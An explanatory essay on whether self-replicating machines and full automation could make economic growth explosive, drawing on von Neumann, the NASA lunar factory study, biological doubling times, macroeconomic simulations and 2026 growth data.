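In the 1940s, von Neumann studied whether a machine could build a copy of itself. This seemed paradoxical because the machine would need a description of itself, which would have to include a description of the description, and so on forever. He solved this by using the description twice. The machine first follows the instructions on a tape to build a second machine. Then it copies the tape without interpreting it and gives the copy to the new machine. Cells use DNA in much the same way.

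*Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes two versions of von Neumann's self-copying machine. In the first, which he worked out only informally, a robot moves through a "sea" of spare parts, picks out the ones it needs and joins them together. The second is a mathematical model on a grid, in which every square is in one of 29 states and changes according to its own state and those of its neighbors. Von Neumann proved that a pattern on this grid can copy itself.

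The proof shows that self-copying is logically possible but doesn't address how the parts are made. Copying is trivial if the supplied parts are complex enough. For example, a robot could "reproduce" by inserting a fuse into an otherwise finished robot. Engineers therefore ask about closure, the share of its own parts that a system can make. *Are self replicating machines feasible* puts the required closure at nearly 100 percent, including all the tools for making the parts.

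In 1980, a NASA summer study tried to design a factory that would meet this requirement, a 100-ton "seed" to be landed on the Moon. In the design that Freitas and Zachary (1981) describe, robots pave a site by melting the soil with focused sunlight, and they dig up more soil as raw material. Chemical plants extract the useful elements, and workshops turn them into parts and assemble the parts into machines.

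Freitas and Merkle give the planned factory's copying time as one year, while their trend for organisms would give about ten years at that weight. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, an earlier workshop on space industry had expected doubling times as short as two months. But the workshop assumed that people on Earth would control many of the machines by radio and that human repairers would work in space.

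NASA never built the factory, and nobody has built a machine that makes all its own parts from raw materials. The Japanese company FANUC came closer than most in January 1981, when it opened a plant where robots made other robots. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* reports that the plant ran without people for one or two shifts out of three, though the company still planned for 100 supervisory staff. Researchers have also built a LEGO robot that assembles copies of itself, and it does so unusually fast for its weight because it starts with ready-made parts.

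Feynman's miniature shop would also fall short of closure. Besides steel and electricity, each copy would need about a kilogram of electronics, abrasives and other supplies from outside. These supplies would make up only 2 percent of its weight, but a reader pointed out that they would account for a much larger share of the work and value. Feynman's plan calls for a billion shops after three years, which would take a million tons of such supplies. The shops could not keep doubling every five weeks unless the output of their suppliers did too.

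The world economy already has full closure, because it makes all its own machines and tools, but it needs people to do so. Feynman describes it as the smallest technological system that can copy itself. A reader objected that a smaller system could also copy itself, since an economy could manage without pianos, for example. Full automation would remove the need for people without requiring any single robot or factory to make everything. Binder's calculation relies on closure across the whole economy, which is easier to achieve than NASA's because the economy can use every existing mine and factory.

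### Doubling in days or weeks

Davidson and Hadshar use biology to estimate how fast growth could become in the last of the three stages they describe for Forethought. They set bacteria aside as probably too simple to produce complex machines. Fruit flies and rats have brains, so they might be a better guide to machines that can carry out complicated instructions. Davidson and Hadshar conclude from these animals that "days or weeks" is a reasonable upper bound on the speed of doubling.

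But a fruit fly makes only fruit flies, from food that other organisms have already made, while industry makes thousands of products and starts with rock. Duckweed and photosynthetic bacteria also multiply quickly without ready-made food, but they build themselves from a few common elements at ordinary temperatures and never have to smelt steel or make a computer chip. Forethought suggests that tiny machines could multiply first and then switch to building larger machines, either by something like instinct or under instructions from AI. No organism does this on an industrial scale, and Forethought concedes that a fly cannot follow arbitrary instructions.

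Other readers thought the estimate was too slow. Evolution didn't select for the fastest possible design, so they saw no reason why engineers should be limited to the speed at which animals reproduce. Nahas supports the premise about evolution, noting that it can only modify existing genes and that in the wild it often favors surviving hard conditions over dividing quickly.

So far, though, engineers have struggled to improve on evolution. When researchers removed genes from a small bacterium to create a minimal cell, it took twice as long to divide as the original. Another team gave a slow strain of *E. coli* two extra places to start copying its DNA, which cut the doubling time from 60 minutes to 56. Freitas and Merkle expect that molecular machines could eventually copy themselves 10 to 100 times as efficiently as organisms of the same size, but their theoretical design would be about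 a thousand times slower than such organisms.

Forethought also estimates very short doubling times without relying on biology. Five percent of the sunlight that hits the Earth could power 100 trillion humanoid robots that each used as much energy as a human body, a billion times as many as people had made by 2025. With a middling learning curve, the number of robots doubles ten times as fast each time production grows 1,000-fold, so a billionfold increase would shorten the doubling time from a year to a few hours. With the slowest learning curve considered, it would fall to a few days.

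The billionfold increase is possible only because there are so few humanoids now. Steel mills and power plants would also have to double, and the world already has many of them. Forethought acknowledges that other equipment could hold back growth, and elsewhere estimates that world energy use can grow only 1,000- to 10,000-fold. If total capital can grow no more than 1,000-fold, the middle curve shortens the doubling time from a year to about five weeks, and the slowest curve shortens it to three months. If capital can grow 10,000-fold, the middle curve shortens it to two and a half weeks and the slowest to two months. On these assumptions, growth would have to stop before the doubling time fell to days, unless industry learned much faster than most industries have.

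Biology therefore sets neither a maximum nor a guaranteed minimum for the speed of an automated economy. Engineers might find designs that evolution missed, but they might also never find one that can both copy itself as fast as a fly and build a power plant. Organisms prove that small systems made of common materials can copy themselves within a day, some using only sunlight and simple chemicals, so physics does not forbid such speeds. This adds little support to the estimate of yearly doubling, which depends on factories and machines that already exist.

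## Whole-economy simulations, forecasts and the growth record so far

Economists use calibrated simulations to study the years when AI does some of the work and people do the rest. Input-output tables don't cover this period, only how fast an economy might copy itself once machines do everything. To run a simulation, economists take a growth model, set its parameters to match today's economy, assume how quickly AI takes over tasks, and calculate output for each year, which anyone can later compare with what happened. Most of the disagreement between simulations comes from the assumed speed of automation, which modelers have to guess.

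### Three scenarios for 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) simulates the American economy up to 2030. Anthropic published the paper through its Anthropic Institute, and its *What will our economic future look like?* credits the model to the company's Economics team. Anton Korinek heads Anthropic's transformative AI economic studies, according to NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026), and also works at the University of Virginia. Charles Jones is an economist at Stanford. Anthropic sells the technology whose effects the paper estimates, and the paper measures current AI use from work people do with Claude.

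In the model, output requires many complementary tasks, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. AI affects only "cognitive" occupations such as management, sales and office work, which employ 62 percent of workers. Each scenario specifies the share of all work tasks that AI could affect, how much of that work it actually does, and how much it raises productivity there. Multiplying these three numbers by labor's 60 percent share of income gives the approximate gain in total factor productivity. In the middle scenario this is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3 percent. (The 0.45 is a natural logarithm and corresponds to a gain of 57 percent.)

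| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work tasks that AI could affect | 20 percent | 30 percent | 50 percent |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20 percent | 40 percent | 60 percent |
| Productivity gain where people use AI | 35 percent | 57 percent | 123 percent |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6 percent | +8.3 percent | +32 percent |
| GDP growth per year | 2.4 percent | 5.4 percent | 15.4 percent |
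| Labor's share of income, now 60 percent | 59 percent | 56 percent | 45 percent |

Even the extreme scenario reaches only about half the threshold for explosive growth. Its growth would eventually fade because AI in this model can take over at most the 62 percent of work that is cognitive. The model stops in 2030 mainly because it leaves out rapid advances in robotics. Faster research contributes almost nothing by then, with the stock of ideas only 0.6 percent larger than it would have been without AI, because research still needs physical work and its benefits take decades to build up. Korinek and colleagues call this a likely lower bound, because the model omits some of the feedback between research and automation. They attach no probabilities to the scenarios.

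The results depend heavily on how much new capital becomes available when its price rises. The next table shows the extreme scenario under different assumptions.

| Extra capital when its rental price rises by 1 percent | GDP compared with no AI | Average wage compared with no AI | Return on capital after wear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | +21 percent | −9 percent | 10.3 percent |
| 3 percent (main version) | +32 percent | +10 percent | 8.3 percent |
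| 6 percent | +37 percent | +18 percent | 7.5 percent |
| Unlimited | +43 percent | +30 percent | 6.5 percent |

If capital is scarce, its owners collect most of the gains and the average worker loses. The main version of the model may be too generous to workers, because it doesn't represent saving decisions and its return on capital is 8.3 percent. Under Ramsey's rule for saving, people whose consumption grew by 15 percent a year would want a return of about 25 percent, assuming a smoothing parameter of 1.5 and an impatience of 2 percent. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that including saving decisions could raise the return substantially, and plan to do so in a later version.

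### Tasks that hold back the rest

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, base their projection on the history of automation. A firm hands a task to a machine once the machine becomes as cheap as a worker, so the switch itself saves almost nothing. The gain comes later, because machines improve at least 5 percentage points a year faster than people do. They estimate that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, their total factor productivity would have barely grown by 2023.

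That estimate depends on how quickly automation spread. Jones and Tonetti measured this by asking ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and mark those that machines did. By this measure, about 2 percent of the remaining tasks were automated each year. If the true rate was half as high, freezing automation in 1950 would have eliminated at least a little under half of the growth, rather than all of it. They call the measurement "heroic" and plan to improve it.

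Their calculation for software shows how much the other tasks matter. Suppose machines become infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share s of all costs, while nothing changes elsewhere. If σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, output is multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

The top two rows of the table come from slides in which Jones and Tonetti applied this formula. The bottom row extends it to an economy close to full automation.

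| Tasks that machines do infinitely well | Output, elasticity 0.25 | Output, elasticity 0.5 | Output, elasticity 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2 percent of costs | 1.007 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| All cognitive work, 33 percent | 1.14 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| 90 percent of costs | 2.2 times | 10 times | 1,000 times |

With an elasticity of 0.5, infinitely good software would raise output by only 2 percent. Perfect automation of all cognitive work would raise output by 50 percent, which would add 4 or 5 percentage points to yearly growth if the automation took a decade. The formula understates the gain somewhat because it ignores the people who would move from automated tasks to the remaining ones.

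In Jones and Tonetti's full simulation, growth rises for at least 75 years and eventually passes 5 percent a year. But output per person is only 4 percent above its old trend by 2040 and 19 percent above it by 2060. These figures come from the January 2026 version of their paper, in which they warn that the numbers will change. In a later revision, they still describe the acceleration as "remarkably slow".

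The slow start is surprising because the baseline economy comfortably meets the condition for explosive growth. Suppose the level of technology, X, starts at 1 and grows at a rate of g × X^(Φ − 1). If Φ (phi) is above 1, growth accelerates and X becomes infinite after 1/((Φ − 1)g) years. The baseline has a Φ of 1.4 and a g of 1.4 percent, so this would take 178 years. Whether machines eventually do everything or people always keep 5 percent of tasks hardly matters for the next 75 years, but the difference is enormous after that.

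*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* objects that the model contains nothing specific to AI and is therefore unlikely to change many optimists' minds. The objection has force because the simulation bases its pace of automation on the past. Jones worked on both this model and Anthropic's, and both use an elasticity of 0.5, yet Anthropic's extreme scenario puts GDP 32 percent higher by 2030. In that scenario, machines take over about 9 percent of the remaining work tasks a year from mid-2026, more than four times the historical rate. In Anthropic's substantial scenario, the rate is between 2 and 3 percent. The comparison is rough because the two papers count tasks differently, but the assumed pace of automation clearly explains much of the difference between their results.

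### A faster simulation

Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* describes results from GATE, a model Epoch released in 2025. In GATE, investment in computing power allows AI to automate more tasks, and the extra output pays for more computing. With the default settings, growth can exceed 20 percent a year when AI has automated 30 percent of tasks. Growth above 30 percent a year requires automating 50 to 70 percent of tasks. Epoch had expected full automation to produce explosive growth but was surprised that partial automation had such large effects.

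Erdil and Besiroglu's calculation suggests why growth can be high even under partial automation. Automating 30 percent of tasks roughly doubles output, so growth would be about 20 percent a year if the change took four years but less than 4 percent if it took 20. High growth at this stage therefore requires machine labor to become abundant, firms to adopt it and workers to change jobs, all quickly. With GATE's optional add-ons switched on, growth is about 12 percent a year when AI has automated 40 percent of tasks. Epoch warns that GATE is likely to predict poorly near or after full automation, so it is of little use for judging how fast a self-copying economy would grow.

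RAND, an American research organization, ran simulations comparing AI that only assists people with AI that can replace them completely. Annual growth is on average 3.8 percentage points higher with complete replacement, and the median difference is 2.6 points. The average exceeds the median because some runs grow much faster than the rest. Both figures are far below what the AK models in earlier sections give for full automation with cheap machine workers and high reinvestment, so assuming complete replacement doesn't by itself determine the growth rate.

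### The case for 4 to 5 percent

Moll and Imas (2026) answer the title question of *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* with "Probably not." They expect AI's capabilities to keep growing explosively, but consider economic growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline for advanced economies, but do not call it a forecast. Alex Imas is Director of AGI Economics at Google DeepMind, according to the interview *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026). Both economists write in a personal capacity.

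They recommend asking how rich people will be in 15 years and working out the growth rate from the answer. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has suggested that AI could push growth to 10 or 15 percent a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in his essay *Situational Awareness* that growth could reach 30 percent or more. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, advises people to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s. The table shows the effect of 15 years of growth at each rate, assuming that each of Douglas's doublings takes one year.

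| Growth per year | Forecast or baseline | Size of the economy after 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | Recent trend in rich countries | 1.3 times |
| 4.5 percent | Moll and Imas | 1.9 times |
| 10 to 15 percent | Amodei | 4 to 8 times |
| 30 percent | Aschenbrenner | 51 times |
| 100 percent | Douglas | 33,000 times |

These sizes show how much the economy would have to grow for the faster forecasts to be right, but surprise at a large number is weak evidence against them. China's output grew more than 30-fold between 1979 and 2018, though it did so by adopting many methods that richer countries already had.

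Moll and Imas accept that a textbook model can easily produce explosive growth, but they object that five assumptions must all hold in practice. First, automation must be fast and reach the whole economy. Second, people must keep spending heavily on what machines make, instead of on human company or scarce physical goods. Third, somebody must buy the output, and firms must invest to produce it. Fourth, AI-driven cyberattacks must not destroy too much value. Fifth, automated research must make technology improve explosively.

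However, explosive growth doesn't need all five. An economy whose machines build more machines can grow very quickly without new technology, and without consumers buying most of the output. Rungcharoenkitkul (2026) warns in *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks* that automation would raise investment's share of output and could leave AI developers with too small a consumer market to reward innovation. But if owners want to expand, robot makers, mines and power plants can sell to one another. Once machines can do every job cheaply, the assumption about automation holds by definition, and few goods would still need human labor.

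This reply holds only once all work, including physical work, is automated. Moll and Imas limit their claim to the next 10 to 15 years and decline to argue about 2080 or 2100. Their baseline and Binder's estimate of yearly doubling could both be right if full automation takes longer than 15 years.

Moll has also bet on the outcome. The fast-growth side wins if US real GDP per person rises at least 15 percent above its previous peak within a single year by the end of 2033. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) lists stakes of $60,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill and two others on the fast-growth side, against $240,000 from Moll and Andrew Ho. At those stakes, both sides would break even on average if the chance of such growth were 20 percent. But the fast-growth side might value the money less in a booming economy, so they may have wanted a higher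 chance than that before accepting.

Economists' forecasts vary just as much. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* contrasts Daron Acemoglu's projection that AI will raise American productivity by 0.71 percent over ten years with Korinek's scenarios, which reach 18 percent growth a year. Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 American adults about AI's abilities and use. When they entered each person's answers into their model, the median result was growth of 5.3 percent a year by 2030.

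According to Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026), the two groups stayed far apart even when they had incentives to find common ground, perhaps because they start from different beliefs about more than AI. Someone who starts from a century of 2 percent growth needs much stronger evidence to expect explosive growth than someone who starts from recent progress in AI.

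### When physical output doubles but GDP doesn't

Some of the disagreement is about what to measure. Real GDP growth is roughly the average growth of the goods and services people buy, weighted by each one's share of spending. When a product becomes abundant, its price usually falls, and its share of spending can fall too.

Suppose people spend half their money on manufactured goods and half on personal services. Factories double their output every year, while the quantity of services never changes. The elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.5. The last column uses a chained index, the method American statisticians use to update the weights every year.

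| Year | Manufactured goods, compared with the start | Share of spending on them at year's end | GDP growth during the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 33 percent | 34 percent |
| 2 | 4 times | 20 percent | 22 percent |
| 3 | 8 times | 11 percent | 13 percent |
| 4 | 16 times | 6 percent | 7 percent |
| 5 | 32 times | 3 percent | 4 percent |

After five years, people have 32 times as many manufactured goods, but GDP has only doubled. That figure correctly reflects how little a 32nd car is worth to someone who still can't find a nurse.

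In this example, Baumol's cost disease slows GDP growth. Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth*, shows that something similar could happen even after full automation. In his example, people buy an old good until a technological advance makes a new one possible, and they come to spend 66 of every 67 dollars on the new good. Production of the new good then stops growing. Production of the old good doubles every year, but because it receives only 1/67 of spending, it adds only 1.5 percentage points to GDP growth. If nobody had invented the new good, measured growth would be 100 percent, although people would be worse off.

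Trammell does not consider this a strong reason to expect slow growth, and thinks that sufficiently advanced AI would probably push world growth above the roughly 10 percent that East Asian countries reached. A reader, Jess Riedel, replied that the result comes from the assumed preferences, and that GDP should still grow rapidly if some people have projects that can absorb any amount of output, such as exploring other galaxies. Trammell (2026) later argued in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* that technology could in principle speed up by many orders of magnitude with little change in real GDP growth.

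For a self-copying economy, the gap is probably smaller than these examples suggest, because GDP includes investment. If owners spend half of all income on new machines and buildings, and the quantity they buy doubles in a year, investment alone adds about 50 percentage points to growth. Even at the present American investment rate of 17.7 percent, the same doubling would add about 18 points. GDP growth could stay below 5 percent only if spending on new capital fell below 5 percent of income while the quantity bought kept doubling.

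Measurement can therefore explain much of the difference between Binder's yearly doubling and a GDP forecast of 20 or 30 percent. The difference between 15 percent and Moll and Imas's 4 to 5 percent comes mainly from different expectations about how soon machines will do most of the work, and little of it comes from measurement.

### Growth up to late 2026

The IMF forecasts that the world economy will grow 3.1 percent in 2026, which shows no sign of explosive growth. *AI Won't Fix Our Debt* (Wolfers, 2026) said in late November that Americans were still waiting for AI's productivity boom.

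The American "AI economy" has grown by 2,000 percent a year, according to the newsletter Import AI's description of a 2026 paper by economists at the University of Virginia, Anthropic and the Bank of Canada. Even growth that fast can have little effect on GDP if the sector is small. An industry that made up 0.01 percent of GDP and grew by 2,000 percent would add only 0.2 percentage points to GDP growth.

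Investment in AI can also raise GDP before AI makes anyone more productive. According to the IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026), GDP data can overstate AI's immediate contribution by counting huge capital outlays, while understating its wider effect on productivity. For example, companies often treat the cost of training a model as a current expense, so it isn't counted as investment. Spending on computers makes up less than 2 percent of American GDP, so doubling the quantity bought within a year would directly add at most about 2 percentage points to growth, and less if Americans imported much of it.

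Skeptics can point to a longer record. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Jones's observation that a desktop computer is now about 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s. American growth stayed near 2 percent throughout. This is good evidence that one abundant input does not make growth explosive while people still do most tasks, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if machines could do those tasks too.

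Growth in 2026 can't show whether AI would make growth explosive, because AI still does so little of the economy's work. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026, AI could affect 14 percent of work tasks and performed about a tenth of that work, or 1.4 percent of the total. By their formula, this would have raised productivity by only about 0.3 percent. Their three scenarios differ by no more than a few tenths of a percent of GDP up to mid-2026, and nearly all the divergence comes after 2027. Both skeptics and believers in full automation should therefore expect slow growth today, and it is evidence only against forecasts that growth would already have taken off.

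Later data could test some of the models. If AI performed 30 percent of all tasks and growth stayed near 3 percent, GATE's default settings would be badly wrong. But growth of 15 percent in 2030 would not prove that an economy can copy itself, since Anthropic's extreme scenario reaches that rate without any advance in robotics. The number of human hours needed to build a robot, a power plant or a chip factory, including the hours spent making the parts, would be more direct evidence. Those hours could fall a long way before GDP changed much.
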